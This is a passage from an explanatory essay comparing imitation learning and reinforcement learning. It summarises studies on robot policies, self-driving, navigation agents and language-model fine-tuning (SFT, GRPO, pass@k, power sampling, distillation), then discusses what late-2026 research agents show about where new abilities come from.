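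Practice made the robot faster and more reliable at particular tasks that people had already demonstrated. The researchers fine-tuned π∗0.6 separately for each task, and people still had to judge the results and reset the scene. The breadth of skills came from demonstrations, as it had in Minecraft.

### More demonstrations instead

Other developers have put more effort into scaling up the data. *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang et al., 2026) combines robot demonstrations with videos of people using their hands. The videos contain no robot commands, so a separate model first compresses the change between two moments into 32 numbers, called a latent action. The policy learns to predict these numbers for all the data, and also the real robot commands where the data includes them. This resembles the labelling of Minecraft videos, except that the labels describe what changed in the scene rather than which key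 someone pressed.

On six tasks with real robots, WLA³ succeeded 81.9% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 66.2% of the time. The models differ in their data, design and training, so this comparison doesn't show why WLA³ did better. A comparison within the project is more informative. When Liu and colleagues increased the data in the main stage of policy training from 5,000 to 20,000 hours, success rose from 57.6% to 81.9%, which cut failures by more than half. Practice had a similar effect on π∗0.6 with far less data, though on different tasks and for one task at a time. WLA³ was compared with the older π0.5 rather than π∗0.6, so it also remains unclear whether enough demonstrations could replace practice.

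By late 2026, the field hadn't settled on either approach, though Levine acknowledged that demonstrations were still the main source of data. Liu and colleagues mention that Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7 can control a kind of robot body it wasn't trained on. This is a harder test of generality than working in a new kitchen.

*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that takes on new tasks without training a policy for them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its weights fixed, operates a robot through software tools for jobs such as measuring distances and planning a grasp. It infers from a few demonstrations what each step should achieve, then saves the steps that pass its checks in a library for later use. The system succeeded 99.9% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 92.4% when the researchers varied the conditions.

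Nie and colleagues argue that if a policy keeps all its skills in its weights, the breadth of its physical data limits its reliability, and each gap requires another round of training. Their system is a generalist in the third sense, because it can learn tasks after training. It also partly supports Byrnes's critics, who said that written notes could make up for frozen weights. But it isn't evidence that imitation alone is enough, because GPT-6 Astra isn't a base model and the system relies on feedback from its own actions. The agent could also complete some tasks without demonstrations, though not reliably enough to save what it had done.

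### Driving

Self-driving cars have an unusually good supply of demonstrations because people drive every day. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. They compared imitation alone with imitation plus RL, which used simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Imitation alone did well in easy situations, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the most difficult situations, adding RL reduced failures by over 38%.

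Both methods used the same human recordings, so the difference can't be explained by one having fewer of them. But RL also trained the policy in simulation, where it was exposed to the consequences of its own mistakes, which recordings of careful drivers rarely show. The result concerns reliability at one familiar task rather than breadth.

Later work dropped human data entirely. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used RL to train a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving among copies of itself. It beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including one based on recorded traffic. The policy trained on about 10,000 times the distance used in Waymo's study, so the experiment shows what RL can do with a fast simulator, but not that RL learns more from the same amount of experience.

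### A controlled comparison in navigation

In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the training method by comparing a clone with an RL agent. Both had to find their way through simulated buildings. Each saw a camera image and the direction and distance to its goal, and could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by ten degrees or stop. The clone learned from the shortest routes between 2,000 pairs of starting points and goals in each of four buildings, while the RL agent practised on the same pairs using the standard algorithm PPO. Both used the same kind of network to choose actions and started from scratch.

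On its training routes, the clone succeeded about 96% of the time and took shorter paths than the RL agent. On new routes in the same buildings, the RL agent beat the clone, succeeding 96.75% of the time. It also beat the clone in 14 buildings that neither had seen. This is only weak evidence about the second meaning of "generalist", because the task stayed the same in the new buildings.

Song then gave the clone the shortest routes between another 2,000 pairs in each training building. This nearly closed the gap on a score that combines success with efficiency. For each attempt, the score is

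$$S \times \frac{l}{\max(p,\,l)}$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $l$ is the length of the shortest path and $p$ is the length of the path taken. An agent that walks 12.5 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.8. But the clone still succeeded much less often than the RL agent.

Song attributes the difference to stitching. The RL agent often fails to reach its goal, and it can later combine parts of those failed attempts into a route for a new task. The clone has seen only successful attempts, so it can only produce routes that resemble them. Song expects the difference to remain even with unlimited perfect demonstrations.

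The results could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the clone's recordings contained no wrong turns, while the RL agent saw plenty of them. The clone's average score equaled its success rate, which means that it took the shortest path whenever it succeeded. It apparently never recovered from a wrong turn. Song also had both agents sample actions from their predicted probabilities, which would have pushed the clone off course more often than always choosing the most likely action. The version of PPO in the paper evaluates actions by the rewards that actually followed them, whereas stitching in offline RL depends on estimates of what could follow. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test whether stitching caused the difference.

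Besides its reward for success, the RL agent received a reward at every step based on how much closer it had come to the goal by the shortest walkable route, which the training program calculated from a map. Without this extra reward, it failed completely. Both agents therefore depended on calculated routes, but only the RL agent got guidance in the places where its own mistakes had taken it. A fairer test would train the imitation agent on the best routes from wrong turns as well as from the original starting points. Engineers could generate these routes before training, and any remaining gap in performance would be much better evidence for Song's explanation.

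## What reinforcement learning adds to language models

Song's clone and RL agent learned from different experience, so any difference between them could have come from the training method or the data. Language models allow a more direct test because researchers can train one copy of a model by SFT and another by RL. In some of these experiments, RL teaches a rule that carries over to new tasks, while SFT teaches only the examples. In others, the base model can solve nearly every problem the RL-trained model can, if given enough attempts.

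### Two ways to train the same model

SFT trains a model to predict a demonstrator's answers, while RL trains it on answers it generates itself, using a reward for each. For mathematics and code, the reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer or runs the code against tests.

GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

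$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, point out that this makes RL a poor way to teach something the model can't yet do at all. SFT doesn't have this problem, because the demonstrator supplies the right answer.

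### When the rules change

The best-known evidence for a real difference between SFT and RL comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They used SFT to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, until it could follow the required format. They then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

In one task, the model had to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A hand of 2, 2, jack and king could therefore be solved as 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 in training and as 11 + 13 + 2 − 2 in the test. In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions such as "northeast" in training, and with relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always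 stated which rule applied.

| Test under the changed rule | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, hands solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in images, hands solved | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, correct steps | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL's gain in the card game is small, and the collapse after SFT is more striking. The collapse happened because the rule never changed in training, so a model could fit the demonstrations perfectly without reading the rule, much as a driving policy could fit its recordings by relying on the brake light.

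*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tests this explanation by varying the instructions during SFT, and the resulting models handled unseen instructions well. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder puzzles, and the two changes together let SFT match or beat RL on the paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise concludes that generalisation depends on the optimisation, the data and the model's ability, rather than being fixed by the SFT objective.

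Agents show the same weakness when their demonstrations lack variety. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) renamed the "click" command in a simulated shop to "press". Agents fine-tuned on recordings of the old shop kept trying to click, even after the shop told them which commands were valid. Models without that fine-tuning almost never made this mistake.

Chu and colleagues also had to train their model by imitation before RL worked. When they applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the verifier couldn't extract an answer. RL also couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT. Much of the benefit in the card game depended on feedback during the task. RL raised performance under the new rule by 6 percentage points when the model had ten chances to check and revise its answer, but by only 0.5 points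 when it had one.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

RL has a clearer advantage in preserving a model's existing abilities. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that SFT on mathematics lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that how much a model forgets when trained on a new task depends on how far its behaviour on that task moves from the original model's. The paper measured this with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. Suppose a base model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in its usual style 39% of the time, and correctly in an unfamiliar style 1% of the time. It could become perfect by dropping the wrong answers and keeping the other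 two in proportion, which gives a divergence of 0.92. It could also become perfect by imitating a demonstrator who always answers correctly in the unfamiliar style, but the divergence would then be 4.6. RL tends towards the first solution because it starts from answers the model already gives.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the benefit mainly to on-policy data rather than other features of RL algorithms. Even data the model generates only at the start of each pass through the training questions may be recent enough to provide it.

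Karan, Chen and Du therefore kept SFT and changed the demonstrations. If $p(x)$ is the base model's probability of writing $x$, and $Z$ is its total probability of writing something acceptable, then the closest distribution that contains only acceptable answers is

$$p_{\mathcal C}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ is acceptable}]}{Z}$$

and its divergence from the base model is $-\ln Z$. In the example above, $Z = 0.4$. Sampling from this distribution is hard when the model rarely succeeds, so they let it see the expert's solution while it writes its own version. The program repeatedly picks a random point in the text and has the model rewrite everything after it. It usually keeps the new version if the base model would have been more likely to write it unaided.

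On chemistry questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.3% before training, 61.8% after SFT on solutions by GPT-5, and 66.0% after SFT on rewritten versions of those solutions. Its average on older skills fell from 59.7% to 52.0% with the original solutions, but only to 58.6% with the rewritten ones. On hard mathematics problems, ordinary SFT lowered a smaller model's score from 31.5% to 24.3%. GRPO raised it to 45.7%, SFT on rewritten solutions to 49.5%, and that SFT followed by RL to 54.5%.

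Training still uses an ordinary imitation loss, but the model being trained helped write the data, so this isn't imitation-only training as defined here. One model also learned poorly from solutions rewritten to suit another. Much of what looks like a defect of SFT seems to come from training a model to copy text very unlike its own.

### Learning which action is worse

A demonstration shows what to do, but not which plausible alternatives to avoid or why. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap by pairing the expert's action at each step of a recording with one the untrained model had suggested. They showed the model each pair in random order and used RL to reward it for picking the expert's action. They then trained it with ordinary cloning and, for some agents, with RL on the task itself.

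| Training of Qwen3-8B | Household tasks, familiar | Household tasks, new | Online shopping | Science experiments (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 85.7% | 79.9% | 28.0% | 21.9 |
| Judging, then cloning | 89.8% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 32.9 |
| Cloning, then RL | 94.3% | 90.8% | 39.5% | 30.5 |
| Judging, cloning, then RL | 96.2% | 91.5% | 42.8% | 34.6 |

Cloning for twice as long left the science score at 22.0, so the improvement there didn't come from extra training. In one household task, the cloned agent repeated a failed action until time ran out, while an agent trained in all three stages worked out what was wrong. In the shop, a cloned agent bought an item without checking that it met the price limit.

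These results show that practice in judging actions helps, but not that a cloned agent can't tell good actions from bad ones, since a cloned policy also ranks actions by giving them different probabilities. It is also unclear whether the judging must be taught with RL. When it was taught with SFT instead, the final agent did slightly better on new household tasks (92.8%) but worse on the others.

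*Agent Learning via Early Experience*, by Kai Zhang and colleagues (2025), proposed a way to learn from alternatives without any reward. The agent tries its own actions as well as the expert's and sees what each leads to. A model then explains why the expert's action was better, and the agent learns to reproduce both the explanation and the expert's action. The method uses the agent's own experience, so it lies between cloning and RL. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it made little difference to Qwen3-8B and lowered Olmo-3-7B's success rate on familiar household tasks from 62.6% to 42.6%. The tests come from a rival group, but they suggest that copying an explanation doesn't reliably teach an agent to make the same judgement itself.

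### When the base model gets more attempts

An RL-trained model may answer more questions correctly because it has learned something new, or because it now more often gives answers that it could already find. Researchers try to separate these by giving each model $k$ attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has probability $p$ of success, then for that problem

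$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 2% of the time. RL raises the first figure to 95% but lowers the second to zero.

| Model | Average over both problems, 1 attempt | Average over both problems, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 96% |
| After RL | 47.5% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and questions about images, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. During one training run, success with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while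 success with 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't explain this well. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model did so for 23. In programming, a wrong solution is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance. The base model also assigned high probability to the solutions that the RL-trained model wrote.

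Other studies also suggest that RL can improve a model's first attempt without expanding the set of problems it can solve in many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, after RL, a small model solved 29 problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The base model could also solve all 29 within 64 sampled attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on a 14-billion-parameter model raised the success rate with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the rate with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

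### Sampling a base model differently

If RL mostly makes good answers more likely, a better way of sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the base model's probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of one token at a time. Suppose one opening step leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to two different solutions with probability 0.3 each. Low-temperature sampling with $\alpha = 4$ weights the openings by $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, so it chooses the first only 16% of the time. Power sampling weights them by $0.4^4$ and $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$, so it chooses the first 61% of the time. It favours steps that lead to one very likely solution over steps that lead to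 many less likely ones.

Computing the sum over all possible answers is impossible, so the program approximates it by repeatedly rewriting the end of an answer and comparing probabilities. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
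| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the sampling temperature alone produced two thirds of RL's gain in mathematics. That is a good reason to ask how AlphaGo's imitation-trained network chose its moves when it lost to the RL network. Power sampling came within four points of RL in mathematics and did better in programming, which the RL training hadn't covered. It also kept the base model's success rate over many attempts.

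However, the RL in this comparison was modest. On a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, it raised the mathematics score only from 40.0% to 40.6%, so beating RL there means little. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also cites later work in which generating several answers and choosing the best recovered most of the gains from power sampling. Base models can clearly do more than one ordinary sample shows, but this doesn't establish that a longer or better RL run would add nothing.

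### Evidence that RL can go further

Some of the replies rely on longer training. When the RL run in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* seemed to have stopped improving, the researchers restarted it for another 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, counting correct answers in the wrong format as correct. Most of the earlier improvement had come from better formatting, so short runs can give a misleading picture of RL.

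Agents provide stronger counterevidence because they can gather information as they work. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that searches documents to answer questions. After three rounds of RL, it scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, and it solved some problems it had previously failed on every attempt. But the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the RL-trained models, so sixteen may be too few to show whether KARL's base model would catch up.

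Under the strictest definition of a new ability, no finite number of attempts can prove that reinforcement learning produced one. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base agent would fail however many times it tried. Hardly anything meets that standard, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof.

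How much RL changes a model's probabilities therefore matters more than whether it adds new steps. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites several studies in which RL mainly changes a few uncertain decisions. In these studies, giving the base model the RL-trained model's choices at those points recovers most of the RL-trained model's accuracy. Suppose a solution depends on 20 such decisions, and the base model gets each right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the probability of getting each decision right to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. The base model could already take every step, but a user limited to 100 attempts would almost never get a solution from it.

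RL still needs an occasional success to reward. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) trained models on artificial tasks that require combining basic skills. RL helped only the models that already produced some complete solutions. Knowing the separate skills wasn't enough, but models began to succeed after supervised training on examples of how to combine them, and RL then greatly improved their performance.

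*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that models gain new abilities from search, interaction or new information, with RL as one part of the system. This fits AlphaGo Zero, whose search found moves that its network then learned to imitate. It also implies that imitation can extend a model's abilities if a demonstrator supplies the new information. For example, Karan, Chen and Du found that a model that had failed some chemistry questions on every attempt solved them in up to 67% of attempts after SFT on rewritten expert solutions.

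### Why an advantage for RL is puzzling

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why RL should help at all when its reward comes from the same data that SFT could use. Suppose people compare pairs of summaries and mark the better one. Developers can train a policy directly on these comparisons, or they can first train a reward model to predict people's choices and then use RL to find a policy that the reward model scores highly. The second method can't add information about what people like, because the reward model learned people's preferences only from the comparisons, and no one judges the new summaries that the policy writes during RL.

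They prove that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. The main condition is that policies and reward models can represent the same preferences. Any policy $\pi$ defines a reward for a complete text,

$$r_\pi(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and the theorem assumes that the available reward models are exactly those that some available policy defines in this way. Fitting the best reward model and then finding its best policy, with a bonus for keeping answers varied, is then a roundabout way of fitting the best policy directly.

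Yet the roundabout method worked better in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser for both methods. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from the roundabout method, which trained on the model's own samples. Extra samples alone didn't explain the gap, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped.

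Their preferred explanation is that judging is often easier than doing. A model can recognise a good route through a maze just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one it has to know which way to turn at every junction. If training finds simple rules more readily than complicated ones, a reward model can learn the simple rule for judging from limited data. RL then has to consider only policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas direct training searches through all policies. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at choosing summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

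The puzzle largely disappears when the reward comes from a proof checker or a set of software tests, because each check shows whether the learner's own new attempt works, which the demonstrations didn't. RL should therefore have its greatest advantage over imitation where checking is reliable and easy, as in mathematics and programming.

### Learning from a teacher trained by RL

A student model can get some of this advantage by imitating a model already trained by RL. DeepSeek-R1 is a large model that learned by RL to write out long chains of reasoning, and its developers used its solutions to train smaller models by SFT. Yue and colleagues tested one with 7 billion parameters. The SFT had widened the range of problems it could solve, and it did better than its base model at every number of attempts. The models they had trained by RL were more reliable within a narrower range of problems,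 so they did not beat their base models at every number of attempts.

RL produced the teacher's solutions, but it may not fully explain them. The teacher was also much larger than the student, so its base model may already have been capable of some of the reasoning that was new to the student.

Ordinary distillation suffers from distribution shift, like other forms of cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answer and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. This gives the student detailed feedback on its own mistakes, but it requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell closed models often withhold.

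When a teacher takes over a task partway through, training needs only the teacher's actions. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* has a student model begin repairing a software fault and a teacher model finish, then fine-tunes the student on the successful repairs. Compared with ordinary imitation, this raised success on SWE-bench Verified by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. A relative gain of 14% would raise a 30% success rate to about 34%. As with DAgger, the benefit comes from showing the student how to continue from situations it got into itself.

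### The agents of late 2026

Systems that combine imitation and RL can now do original research. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*, comes with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Aaronson also reports that OpenAI proved L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to a computation with very little memory.

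*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, also estimates how often the company's agents complete more routine research tasks without help. For assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

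These systems first learned to predict human text, then trained with RL and produced mathematics that no demonstrator had. Starting with imitation therefore doesn't limit a system to what people already know. But these results can't show that imitation alone would have been enough, or how much of the success came from RL, because the base model, its later training, its tools and the number of attempts all contribute to a proof.

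A fair comparison would give the base model the same tools, proof checker and amount of computing as the finished agent. This would be especially informative in mathematics, where a checker can find one correct proof among a million failures. Outsiders can't make this comparison for these systems because OpenAI hasn't released their weights. The base models that researchers have been able to run can fix some software bugs, but those tasks are much shorter than a research project.

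The length of a solution may matter a great deal. If the solution in the earlier example depended on 100 uncertain decisions instead of 20, the base model would succeed about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, far more than anyone could run. The RL-trained model would need only about 120 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can correct mistakes.

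The comparison will also get harder to interpret. As people publish proofs, programs and records of work by RL-trained agents, some of this material will enter the text used to train new base models. Those models will still learn by imitation alone, but some of what they imitate will be the result of RL.
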